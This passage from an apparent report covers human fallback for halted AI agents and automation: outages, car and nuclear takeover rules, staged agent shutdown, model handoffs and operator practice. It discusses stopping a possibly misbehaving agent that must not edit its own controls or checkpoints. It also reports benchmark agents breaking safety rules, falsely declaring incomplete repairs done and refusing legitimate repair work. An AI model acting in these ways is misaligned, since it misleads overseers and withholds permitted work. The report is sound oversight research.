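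At a March 2026 hearing, Waymo also said it had created a system for ranking problems by priority, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The company would not tell the city's supervisors how many more staff it had hired for surges. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that the support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

Another way to prevent overload is to run fewer cars. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, wrote in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available if necessary. Waymo followed the forecast for a storm on 18 November 2026, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 AM, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The smaller fleet meant that fewer cars could get stuck, but several still caused traffic jams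 because they could not get through flooded streets, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

Storms can be forecast, though, and a fix for one shared cause may not help with the next. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes how Waymo cars caught in San Francisco's holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked the road. A car with a flat battery needs a tow truck, however quickly a remote assistant answers. A company could therefore run out of tow trucks or drivers while its remote assistants had nothing to do.

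### When a shared AI service fails

Companies that rely on AI agents can also lose them all at once, because many agents run on models from the same few providers. On 23 November 2026, users of Anthropic's models got an unusual number of errors for 1 hour and 18 minutes. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) quotes the company's status page, which listed the large and small models together. A customer who planned to fall back on a smaller Claude model would have got errors there too.

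A second provider offers better but not complete protection, because several providers can have trouble on the same day, as four did on 3 September 2026. Even if such failures have no common cause, a provider that is still working may struggle when its rivals' customers all switch to it at once.

An organisation whose agents have stopped faces a problem similar to the blackout. In the earlier example, an engineer needs 25 minutes to rescue a batch of locked accounts and has 30 before payments fail. Suppose an outage halts 40 agents, each with one batch locked, and four engineers are free. They can rescue only four batches in time. If each engineer then works through nine more, the last customers get their accounts back after 250 minutes. Somebody must also choose which four batches to rescue first, probably without knowing much about the other 36.

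Work also builds up while agents are down. Imagine an insurer that receives 1,000 enquiries an hour, of which agents answer 900 and ten employees answer 100. If the agents fail for 78 minutes, 1,170 enquiries go unanswered. If the agents can handle 1,200 an hour once they are back, they need almost four more hours to catch up.

The insurer would need 90 more trained people within minutes to keep up during the outage. If the outage affected only its own system, it might borrow some from a contractor. But when the provider itself fails, the contractor's other clients want the same people, and the contractor's staff may depend on the same model. Agreements to share staff in an emergency help much less if everyone who signed them uses the same provider.

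Organisations' responses to such outages are poorly documented. Status pages and complaint counts show when a service failed, but not what its customers did next. Two cases described earlier give some idea. Hugging Face's investigators switched to a model they could run themselves, and the customer-support workers studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues carried on without their AI's suggestions.

Both cases are encouraging, but in both the organisation still employed people to do the work. In customer support, each customer was already talking to a human agent, so an outage took away the human agent's AI assistant but left no customer unattended. An insurer that has cut its staff to ten because AI agents handle the rest could leave many customers unattended, even if all ten are excellent. In an outage, the number of people a company keeps may matter more than how good its backup plan looks.

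*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect on work. Knowledge workers went four days without language models, kept diaries and were then interviewed. The study found that gaps appeared in how they worked. But the participants had agreed to give up the tools, and everyone else could still use them. In a real outage, the colleagues they would ask for help would have lost the tools too.

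A provider or government can also withdraw a model permanently. On 27 February 2026, the New York Times reported that President Trump had ordered the US government to stop using Anthropic after a dispute with the Pentagon. Like an outage, such an order affects every agency at once, but waiting for the service to return won't help. An agency with several months' notice can test another model and move its agents over one at a time. If agencies get only a day, they all have to find people for their unfinished work at the same time.

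## Designs that do not depend on an immediate human takeover

If 40 agents halt and an organisation has four engineers and half an hour to respond, it cannot solve the problem by hiring more people. Designers can give the engineers more time by making each system reach a safe state when it halts, so that people can resume the work later. Car makers and nuclear engineers have developed this idea furthest, and their rules specify how many seconds or hours a machine must manage without human help.

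### How an automated car stops itself

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a Level 3 car must do when its driver fails to respond. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing lanes. The first version capped speed at 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself while coming to a stop.

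The sequence begins with a takeover request, or "transition demand" in the regulation. If the reason is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never reacts. For unexpected problems, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car issues the request as soon as it detects them.

The table describes a car travelling at 130 km/h whose driver does nothing. The distances are calculated as if the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes in a straight line at 4 m/s², normally the hardest braking the regulation allows at this stage.

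| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving, shuts off films and games on its screens, and gives a visual warning with sound or vibration | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Intensifies the warning, which must now include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins the "minimum risk manoeuvre": turns on the hazard lights and slows down | 361 m |
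| About 19 seconds | Stands still, and will not move off without the driver | 524 m |

The driver can take over at any point in these 19 seconds. If they only take hold of the wheel, the system must first confirm that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or a mirror. In the earlier illustration, about 1 driver in 370 had still not acted after 10 seconds, and under this regulation that driver's car would come to a stop.

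Ten seconds would be far too long if the driver had to deal with an obstacle. The car's sensors need a range of only 150 metres, which the car covers in about 4 seconds at 130 km/h. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, braking fully if necessary. Because the car can drive safely for a while before a person takes over, it does not need to detect trouble half a kilometre away.

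The car also has to check throughout the journey that someone is available to take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the past 30 seconds. In that case, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before issuing a request. If a manufacturer used the full time allowed at each step, the car would stop about 64 seconds after a driver fell asleep at 130 km/h.

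A "minimum risk" stop still carries some risk, because the car may have to stop in its own lane if it cannot reach the hard shoulder. A stationary car on a motorway is in some danger and can endanger others, as the stalled taxis in San Francisco did. The protection is also weakest when the car is badly damaged. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may start to stop immediately, but the regulation allows for the possibility that it no longer meets the usual requirements. It must then try to hand control safely to the driver, who has less time than usual and a car in worse condition.

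### What became of Level 3 cars

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot became the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States in late 2023. According to InsideEVs, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that the updated S-Class, the company's flagship saloon, would not have it.

Mercedes told WardsAuto that it withdrew the system after reassessing American regulation, which requires approval state by state, and the system's value to customers. It did not cite drivers' inability to take over safely. A news report quoted on Slashdot also mentions middling demand and high production costs, and describes the withdrawal as temporary.

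These reasons are plausible. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that American customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year for a system that worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. In Germany the limit eventually rose to 95 km/h. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* says that having to be ready to resume control within seconds was one of the things that put buyers off. The takeover requirement may therefore have hurt sales, but that does not show that drivers failed to meet it.

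Other manufacturers reached similar conclusions. BMW's head of research and development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, and the company is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series. Stellantis shelved its own in 2025, citing cost, difficulty validating it and limited customer interest. S&P Global, which reports both decisions, concludes that the first Level 3 systems work technically but make no commercial sense.

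Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with a more capable Level 2 system that can handle city streets but needs constant supervision. According to WardsAuto, turning it into a Level 3 system would mainly require adding backup steering, braking and power. These let a car bring itself to a stop after a failure. Drive Pilot normally gave drivers at least 10 seconds to take over, but with the new system they may have to act at once, partly because this backup equipment is expensive. Mercedes still plans a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and is testing driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi.

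### Thirty minutes and seventy-two hours

ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, says a plant should protect itself for about 30 minutes before it needs any human action. If a fault could cause harm sooner, the safety systems should start automatically and handle it without human help. The designers must also show that operators will then have enough time to detect the fault, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out, which are much the same stages as in any other takeover.

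The guide quotes guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency that suggests allowing operators at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. Western European regulators count the 30 minutes from the event that starts the fault, whereas ONR counts from when the operators learn of it. If a fault stayed hidden for 10 minutes, the operators would have 20 minutes left under the first method and the full 30 under the second. An organisation that writes a similar rule for AI agents should use ONR's method, because an agent's mistakes can go unnoticed for much longer than 10 minutes.

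Operators may act sooner and can start safety systems themselves, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct automatic response. The European rules also allow a design that relies on faster human action if its makers can justify it and crews regularly practise the written procedure in a full simulator. The international standards require designers to consider how an operator might make an accident worse by misdiagnosing it, as the pilots of Air France 447 did.

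The 30 minutes is a cautious design convention, not a measured human limit. ONR accepts that the rule may be of little value in simpler facilities, and uses realistic estimates instead when calculating the overall risk of an accident. But the rule is more practical than the phrase "in a timely manner" because an inspector can check whether a design meets it.

Some newer reactors have a much longer grace period. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because it keeps producing heat, and most plants remove this heat with powered pumps. *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, a review by the US nuclear regulator (NRC), describes how Westinghouse's AP1000 instead relies on gravity, stored energy and the tendency of warm water to rise. The valves that start the cooling run on batteries, open and close with the flow of water, or move to a safe position if they lose compressed air.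 These passive systems should work for 72 hours without operators or outside help, compared with the 30 minutes required by the British rule.

After 72 hours, powered equipment may have to refill the passive systems or take over the cooling. According to NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Nonsafety Systems for Passive Advanced Light Water Reactors* (2014), the plant must rely on equipment and supplies already on site for the next four days, and its plans may count on deliveries only after the seventh day. The designers have therefore specified how long the safe state lasts and what people must provide afterward.

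Passive systems may not work when needed. The forces that drive them are weak, so a valve that would open under a pump's pressure could stick. The NRC also had little operating experience with such systems when it reviewed the design, and tests reduced the uncertainty but did not remove it. The AP1000 therefore keeps powered pumps as a first line of defence, and the NRC requires extra checks on the most important ones.

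### Stopping an agent in stages

A software agent is in a safe state when the records are consistent, customers can carry on, and no harmful action is waiting to run. An agent can reach such a state only if its designers have planned for it.

Designers can divide an agent's work into short steps and save a checkpoint, a complete record of the state of the work, after each one. An agent that has to stop can then finish its current step or undo it by rolling back to the last checkpoint. Rollback works only for reversible actions, so deletions, payments and messages to customers should come last, after a person or a test has checked the rest of the work. A simpler program can keep the essential service running while the agent is stopped.

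The move of 40,000 customer accounts shows what this is worth. The engineer gave the order during batch 52, and the agent stopped 35 seconds later, halfway through batch 53. In a staged stop, a small control program would receive the order instead and do the following:

1. Forbid the agent to start another batch.
2. Let batch 52 finish, which takes 20 more seconds.
3. Suspend the deletion of the old database, scheduled for 18:00.
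4. Save a list of which customers are in which database.
5. Keep the website running, with each customer directed to the right one.

| | Abrupt stop | Staged stop |
|---|---|---|
| Last batch touched | 53, half finished | 52, finished |
| Customers who cannot pay | 500 | None |
| Partial copies left behind | 310 | None |
| Old database | Disappears at 18:00 unless someone notices | Stays until a person approves the deletion |
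| Time until serious harm | None, because customers are already locked out | Hours, until the monthly billing that evening |

The staged stop also ends the copying 15 seconds sooner, because the control program acts at the next boundary between batches. The engineer still has to find out what happened to the security settings, tell the finance team about the delay and learn that the German accounts must not move yet, but 500 customers no longer have to wait during a 25-minute investigation.

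A power cut leaves no time for any of these steps, so the safest designs don't need the agent to act for the outcome to be safe. Most databases can treat a batch as a single transaction and automatically undo it if it is interrupted. Locks can expire after two minutes. The deletion can require fresh approval at 18:00, much as the AP1000's air-powered valves move to a safe position when the air fails. If an outage stopped 40 agents built like this, four engineers would have the rest of the day to restart the work, instead of half an hour to rescue 40 batches.

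These precautions add overhead from short batches, make the company pay for both databases for longer, and require someone to test the control program. Rollback also becomes less useful over time, because customers who have already moved keep making payments in the new database. A safe state for an agent therefore needs a time limit, as a reactor's does, and the handoff note should include the time it expires.

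### When the agent itself is the danger

A staged stop would give the agent that was changing security settings another 20 seconds of access to customer data.

A rough calculation shows when that is worth it. Let *C* be the extra cost of stopping abruptly, *D* the damage the agent could do while it finishes, and *p* the probability that it does this damage. An abrupt stop is better if:

*p* × *D* > *C*

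If locking out 500 customers costs the company €5,000 and a stolen customer database would cost €2 million, the abrupt stop is better whenever the chance of a theft exceeds 0.25%. An engineer who has just seen unexplained changes to the security settings could hardly be confident that the risk was lower than that, but probably could be if the agent were stopping only because it had used up its budget.

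Designers can avoid much of this conflict by not relying on the agent to wind down its own work. The control program can withdraw the agent's passwords and permissions, then have the ordinary copying software finish the batch or undo it. The control program needs its own permissions, and the agent must not be able to edit it or cancel its instructions. The same principle applies in British nuclear plants, where operators cannot cancel a correct safety action.

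If the agent may have been misbehaving for some time, undoing the batch is safer than finishing it, and even the last checkpoint may be unreliable. Suppose the logs show that the first strange change came during batch 40. The company can trust the checkpoint after batch 39, but has to inspect the 13 batches since then before relying on them. Frequent checkpoints let the engineer discard or recheck only the suspect part. They should be stored where the agent can't alter them, or a misbehaving agent could damage both the evidence and the backup.

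### Handing the work to a second AI

An organisation short of people might have another AI model finish the job. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, studied when a weaker model can take over from a stronger one. They wanted to save money on the strongest models, but their results are also relevant to emergencies. Their main weaker model, Qwen 3.8 27B, can run on a company's own workstation, so it would still be available if a cloud provider's models were not.

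The researchers let one model begin a task, stopped it partway and gave its files and history to a second model. The table shows results for Qwen and the stronger Kimi K3 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks in real open-source projects.

| Who did the work | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 29.2% |
| Kimi alone | 73.5% |
| Kimi for the first 30%, then Qwen | 69.9% |
| Kimi for the first 45%, then Qwen | 72.6% |
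| Kimi for the first 75%, then Qwen | 76.1% |
| Qwen for the first 30%, then Kimi | 62.0% |
| Qwen for the first 75%, then Kimi | 50.4% |

*Percentages of the work refer to how far the first model had got in an earlier complete run.*

Once Kimi had done a third to a half of the work, Qwen could usually finish tasks that it could not have done alone. With the latest handoff, the pair solved three more tasks than Kimi alone, which may be chance. Handoffs worked less well with GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model. A handoff at 30% cut the solve rate from 68.1% to 56.6% at best, and the rate recovered to about 67% only when the handoff came at 60%.

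Li and colleagues looked at tasks in which Qwen failed after an early handoff but succeeded after a later one. By the later point, the stronger model had usually produced a real draft, tests had shown what was wrong with it, and only a narrow repair remained. In one task, the models had to fit curves to data from a laboratory instrument. Qwen failed when it took over before the stronger model had worked out that the horizontal axis needed converting, and succeeded when it took over afterwards. In another task, the stronger model left a program that still did not work, but it had located the fault, which was enough for Qwen to fix it.

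Bad early work held back even a strong successor. Kimi solved far fewer tasks when it took over after Qwen had done most of the work than when it started from scratch, and fewer still when it had to read Qwen's whole history instead of consulting a log file as needed. Li and colleagues suspect that a predecessor's reasoning can bias the model that reads it. An organisation that replaces a struggling agent with a better one should therefore consider restarting from the last good checkpoint.

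These handoffs were much easier than emergencies. The researchers chose when they happened, the first model had been making normal progress, and nothing got worse while the second one read the files. A power cut that is equally likely at any point in a task will come before the 30% mark three times in ten, when a weaker model may have little to build on. The strong models were also unreliable at choosing a good moment. When prompted to hand over once the work was ready, Kimi never did in 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 did in 6, and GPT-5.6 Sol did every time. The researchers therefore trained a separate small model to decide when to hand over.

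In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a job closer to what a backup would face. They broke copies of working business software, including a chat service and an online shop, in 20 different ways. Agents had an hour to repair each fault while simulated customers kept using the software. A repair counted only if the service recovered under this traffic, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of whatever had caused the fault, and the agent had stayed within its permissions.

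The best setup, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting, succeeded in about 65% of its repair attempts. Averaged over all their settings, the ten models ranged from 26% to 59%. The agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, when a person might still be getting oriented. They mainly struggled to tell when they had finished. In 1,638 attempts, the agent took every action in the reference solution, yet only 59% of these attempts passed. About half of the rest failed only because the service had not recovered, sometimes because a backlog was still clearing or the original fault had left damaged records. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing something it had already fixed.

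Agents also judged partial repairs poorly, declaring 549 of 595 incomplete repairs finished. Across the eight models with five reasoning-effort settings, success rose only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest. Repeated refusals by models that mistook the work for hacking also counted as failures, as they would in a real emergency.

A 65% success rate may be good enough for a backup if a failed attempt does no harm, but it is poor if the agent can damage a stable service. Human experts may still do much better. Fu and colleagues cite a separate test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. Models are improving quickly, so these figures may become outdated. For now, the pattern of failures suggests having a second AI gather evidence and attempt narrow, reversible repairs, and using a separate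 test under real traffic to determine whether the repair worked.

### Faults that reach the backup too

A backup is worth much less if it fails for the same reason as the main system. Suppose the main system fails in a fraction *p* of jobs. A fraction *s* of those failures have a cause that also stops the backup, and in the remaining cases the backup fails with probability *q*. The chance that both fail is:

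*p* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*)

If the main agent fails in 1 job in 100 and the backup in 1 in 20, with no shared causes, both fail in 1 job in 2,000. If one in five of the main agent's failures also stops the backup, both fail in about 1 job in 417. Eliminating all the backup's other failures would reduce this only to 1 in 500. Beyond a certain point, an organisation therefore gains more from a backup that differs enough from the main agent to share fewer causes of failure than from one that is more reliable on its own.

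Two models from one provider share its data centres and its login system. Models from different providers may still rely on the same false document or misread an ambiguous instruction the same way. They may also use the same tools, so an expired password would stop both. The backup's success rate on ordinary tasks is also misleading, because the backup gets the jobs that the main system failed, which tend to be harder than average. Neither Li and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues measured how often two models fail on the same job for the same reason, so *s* is a guess.

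Nuclear engineers deal with shared faults by building the backup on a different principle. The AP1000 reactor's main safety controls are digital, but a hardwired system can still trigger key safety actions if the digital one fails, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). A second copy of the same software would have the same programming errors. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a short conventional program with fixed rules, like the one that kept the website running in the staged stop. It can't finish the move to the new database, but inputs that cause errors in a language model won't make it fail in the same way.

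### Tasks that cannot simply stop

Some tasks have no safe state that can be reached quickly. An airliner over an ocean may be hours from a runway, and a person or an automated system has to fly it until it lands. An electricity grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. If control lapses and supply and demand differ too much, equipment disconnects to prevent damage and customers lose power. Shutting the grid down on purpose would also cause a blackout, and restarting it can take many hours. An AI agent defending a computer network during an attack is in a similar position, because the attacker continues when the agent stops.

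Designers can still separate the part of such a task that must continue from the part that can wait. When airspeed readings are unreliable, a simple automatic mode could in principle hold the standard pitch and thrust for that situation, giving a crew like that of Air France 447 several minutes to work out what had failed. The mode would need reliable readings of its own, and it would not help an aircraft that was already stalling.

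On a grid, local equipment at power stations already corrects small imbalances within seconds, without waiting for instructions. An AI agent that plans how much each station should generate could therefore halt without causing an immediate blackout, as long as the stations keep following its last plan. The plan becomes less accurate as demand changes, and the grid's reserves have to make up the difference. How long people have depends on the size of those reserves:

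grace period = spare capacity / rate at which demand departs from the plan

With 600 megawatts in reserve and demand rising 20 megawatts a minute faster than planned, the operators have 30 minutes before the reserve runs out. If the agent had run the grid more efficiently and kept only 100 megawatts in reserve, they would have five minutes. In either case, they must still know how to draw up a new plan by hand and finish it in that time.

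## How organisations can keep fallback operators competent

Even with half an hour of reserve power, a grid operator has to know how to plan the grid by hand. If an AI agent normally does the planning, the operator has to practise separately. Nuclear and aviation regulators have required regular practice for decades, and employers who rely on AI agents can learn from the strengths and gaps in their rules.

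### Rules that count practice

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires licensed operators of American nuclear reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to stay active. That is 56 to 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a qualified colleague before they resume, including a tour of the whole plant and the handovers between shifts.

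Ordinary shifts give little practice in handling emergencies, so the rules also require a written examination, an annual operating test and rehearsals of specific events. Every year, operators practise shutting down the plant and responding to losses of coolant and electrical power. Every two years, they practise handling rarer problems, such as control rods that will not move or a fault in an automatic control system. They can do these exercises in a simulator that closely resembles their own plant. But senior operators get credit for directing an exercise while someone else works the controls, which maintains their judgement but not their manual skills.

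Airline pilots have a simpler rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification*. To fly as a required crew member, they must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft, or in a simulator, in the past 90 days. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three more take-offs and landings under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes such simulator sessions as routine for the relief pilots on international flights.

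The rule is easy to enforce, but three landings is little practice. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's study made about ten every 90 days, and 7 of 27 still exceeded the licensing limits when they flew by hand. The rule also counts tasks that pilots still do regularly, and requires no practice in navigating without the computer or finding a faulty instrument, where Casner and colleagues found pilots weakest.

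### When regulators only encourage practice

The US air safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has mostly relied on advice to get pilots to fly by hand between take-off and landing. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported an increase in handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in training and, when the workload was low, on ordinary flights.

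Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA could not tell whether anything had changed. According to its report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), senior officials thought pilots used automation 90% of the time but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged manual flying allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

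Testing did not ensure that pilots flew manually. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. The auditors also reviewed airlines' initial simulator programmes, and none specified how much time pilots should spend flying manually.

Pilots' own reports of how they fly are a poor substitute for measurement. The auditors cite a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the pilots flew using only basic instruments, their average scores on the manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the FAA standard of 4. On their usual flights, they may have been following steering guidance on the display, which is different practice from flying on basic instruments alone.

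A 2013 rule required airlines to train pilots for unreliable airspeed and for manually flown arrivals and departures, but they had until 2019 to comply, ten years after the crash of Air France 447.

Regulators still disagree about how much pilots should fly by hand with passengers on board. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that pilots periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially whole flights. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union's regulator, EASA, is more cautious and calls for a careful assessment of when such practice is appropriate. Both documents are advisory, and European airlines' policies range from using full automation at all times except take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

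The FAA also advises airlines not to set quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless they have validated scientific evidence for the number. Pilots could fill a quota with easy hours in clear weather, but without a minimum an airline has nothing to check, and the auditors found that most airlines were not checking. The nuclear rules are better because they require both a minimum amount of practice and a test of whether it worked.

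### Why a better checker can leave people less able

An employer's incentives can also conflict with advice to practise. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors, for example in software changes, with help from an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable.

In the main illustration, human skill falls by 15% each period unless practice or training replaces what is lost. Practice and training both cost money and take effect only in the next period. The organisation bears the full cost of every missed error and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its expected costs over time.

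The strength of the evidence is measured by d′, which describes how well faulty work can be told apart from good work. Human skill and the automated checker both add to its square:

d′² = 0.25 + human skill + checker's contribution

share of errors caught = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

The 0.25 is what someone without special training could contribute. Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point, and the 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%. The limit on false alarms is needed because staff could otherwise catch every error by rejecting all the work.

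| Automated checker | Human skill kept | Caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught 5 periods later | Caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker gives up routine practice and keeps only a little training, because more human skill would catch few additional errors. According to the formula, raising skill from 0.48 to 5.12 would increase the share of errors caught from 99.3% to 99.9%, compared with an increase from 53% to 87% with the weakest checker. Almost all the benefit for the organisation with the strongest checker would come during outages, when detection would rise from 21.5% to 75.0%, but outages are too rare to justify routine practice.

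This is a reasonable choice if the organisation cares only about its average costs. Over a long period, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0% with the weakest. But during outages it misses 41.3% instead of 23.0%. An attacker who could choose when to introduce an error would wait for an outage.

Many employers also have a weaker incentive than the one in the model, because customers bear part of the harm. When the organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm, its detection at the start of an outage falls from 50% to 23%.

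Requiring a minimum level of skill would be fairly cheap in the model. If the organisation with the strongest checker had to keep its operators able to catch at least half of all errors unaided, its costs would rise by about 15% but would still be less than half of what it would pay with the weakest checker. It could therefore keep most of the savings from better automation and spend a small part on practice.

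### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation that plans to retrain people after a failure has to get through the time before the training takes effect. In a separate example, Gan and Gan assume that a task requires a skill of 1, that people lose 10% of their skill each period, and that new training first helps four periods after the outage begins. Staff who start at 1 are good enough for the first decision, but their skill then drops to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To be good enough for the fourth decision, they must start with:

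1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

In general, for training that first helps after *L* periods:

skill needed at the start = skill demanded / (share kept each period)^(*L* − 1)

The engineers in the earlier database example had a skill level of 7, and the repair required 6. If their skill shrank by 10% a month, it would be 6.3 after one month and 5.7 after two. A four-month training programme would finish too late unless they had started at about 8.2. They would need less spare skill if colleagues were already partway through training, but not if the organisation only planned to start training someone.

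A loss of 10% a month is plausible, because Tatel's estimate for accuracy in movement skills implies roughly that rate if the loss is steady. The ability to diagnose a fault may fade at a different rate.

The detection figures, in which staff caught 75.0% of errors unaided with one checker and 21.5% with a better one, also come from a model with invented settings, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. At Tatel's rate of forgetting, each period in the main illustration would last six or seven weeks, so the ten periods of recovery would take about 15 months. Outages in the illustration last more than eight periods on average, or about a year. An outage could last that long if an AI model's maker withdrew it, but recent failures of AI services lasted hours. Nobody has time to retrain in a failure that short, so the outcome depends on how well people perform at the start.

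In a long outage, people would also get practice by doing the work by hand. Gan and Gan acknowledge that this would reduce the reserve needed. This practice would help less with faults so rare that staff might not see one during the whole outage.

The result that better checkers reduce practice depends on the assumption that a checker substitutes for human skill. But an expert might get more out of a good checker than a novice, for example by recognising which of its warnings matter. The organisation would then have a reason to keep its experts in practice. The model also leaves out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which could make people perform worse while the checker is working.

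Gan and Gan propose an experiment that could answer some of these questions. An organisation would introduce the checker to its teams in random order and regularly test how well everyone works without it. It could also randomly assign extra training to see whether this makes up for the lost practice.

### Whether rehearsed emergencies prepare people for surprising ones

People can practise an emergency and still fail to recognise it when it happens, as the Air France 447 co-pilots did with unreliable airspeed.

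In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave airline pilots abnormal events both in the scripted form used in training and in a less predictable form. According to the Inspector General's summary, they found that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. They recommended turning off the automation in training, so that pilots learn to recognise an abnormal situation without its alerts.

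An older study supports this. Gawron and Jones (2002) report that all 40 pilots in a test recovered from an upset caused by windshear, a sudden change in the wind. But few pilots had been taught, or understood, how to use bank to recover when the nose is too high, and recovery from stalls caused by ice was inadequate. Training seems to help mainly with the emergencies it covers.

Varied training may help people apply what they know to new situations. In a simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots spent about half an hour practising with engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar aircraft. Half were told in advance which failure was coming and repeated nearly identical runs. The others practised the failures in mixed order, with changes in timing, wind and the side affected, and before each new block they knew only that something would go wrong. All the pilots then faced a new scenario in which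 an engine lost power and the rudder later became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in flight.

The difference is large, but the groups were small and the test came soon after practice, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. The half hour of varied practice also seems to have helped pilots only with uneven thrust, the kind of problem they had practised. In another surprise test, the airspeed reading gradually became false, and the two groups took about equally long to identify the fault.

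The pilots with varied training took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the worse one.

Surprise training might also reduce the effects of shock. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports that pilots who were more startled by simulated events were slower on a simultaneous listening task. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* suggests that training with varied, unexpected scenarios could make pilots less afraid of surprises. The experiment with 20 pilots supports this only weakly. Pilots who had varied practice reported somewhat less startle in the related test, but the difference could have been due to chance.

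An employer could build varied exercises from records of real cases in which an AI agent's work halted. Engineers might take over one job halfway through a batch, another after a failed test, and a third in which the agent's summary is wrong. If every exercise involved the same 500 locked accounts, the engineers would soon memorise the answer without learning to diagnose problems.

### Choosing ways to stay in practice

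The methods differ in what they exercise, so an employer will probably need more than one.

| Method | What it exercises best | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with varied scenarios | Diagnosis and rare emergencies | Small experiments with pilots; benefits mostly limited to related problems | Keeping the simulator realistic |
| Scheduled work without AI | Routine skill and knowledge of the current system | Pilots who have flown recently fly more accurately, though this is mostly a correlation | Slower work during those hours |
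| Rotation between jobs | The number of people who know a task | Little direct evidence | Less practice per person in each job |
| Unannounced removal of the AI | Noticing the halt and getting started | Predictable tests can overstate readiness | Risk to live work |
| Outage drill for a whole organisation | Staffing, communication and access to systems | Useful for finding gaps, less clear for individual skill | Many people's time at once |

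Aviation simulators are expensive because they have to reproduce an aircraft. A software company can often use a copy of its own system instead, which costs far less. But a copy made last year may lack changes the agents have made since, so engineers would be practising on an outdated system.

Scheduled work without AI avoids this problem because people practise on the current system. It also has a limited effect on output. Suppose engineers work one day a month without AI. In a month with 21 working days, the company loses at most one day's output, or 4.8%, however productive AI makes them on the other days. If AI doubles their output, the loss is 2.4%. Choosing the work is harder, because routine cases maintain familiarity but the agents will mostly hand people unusual ones.

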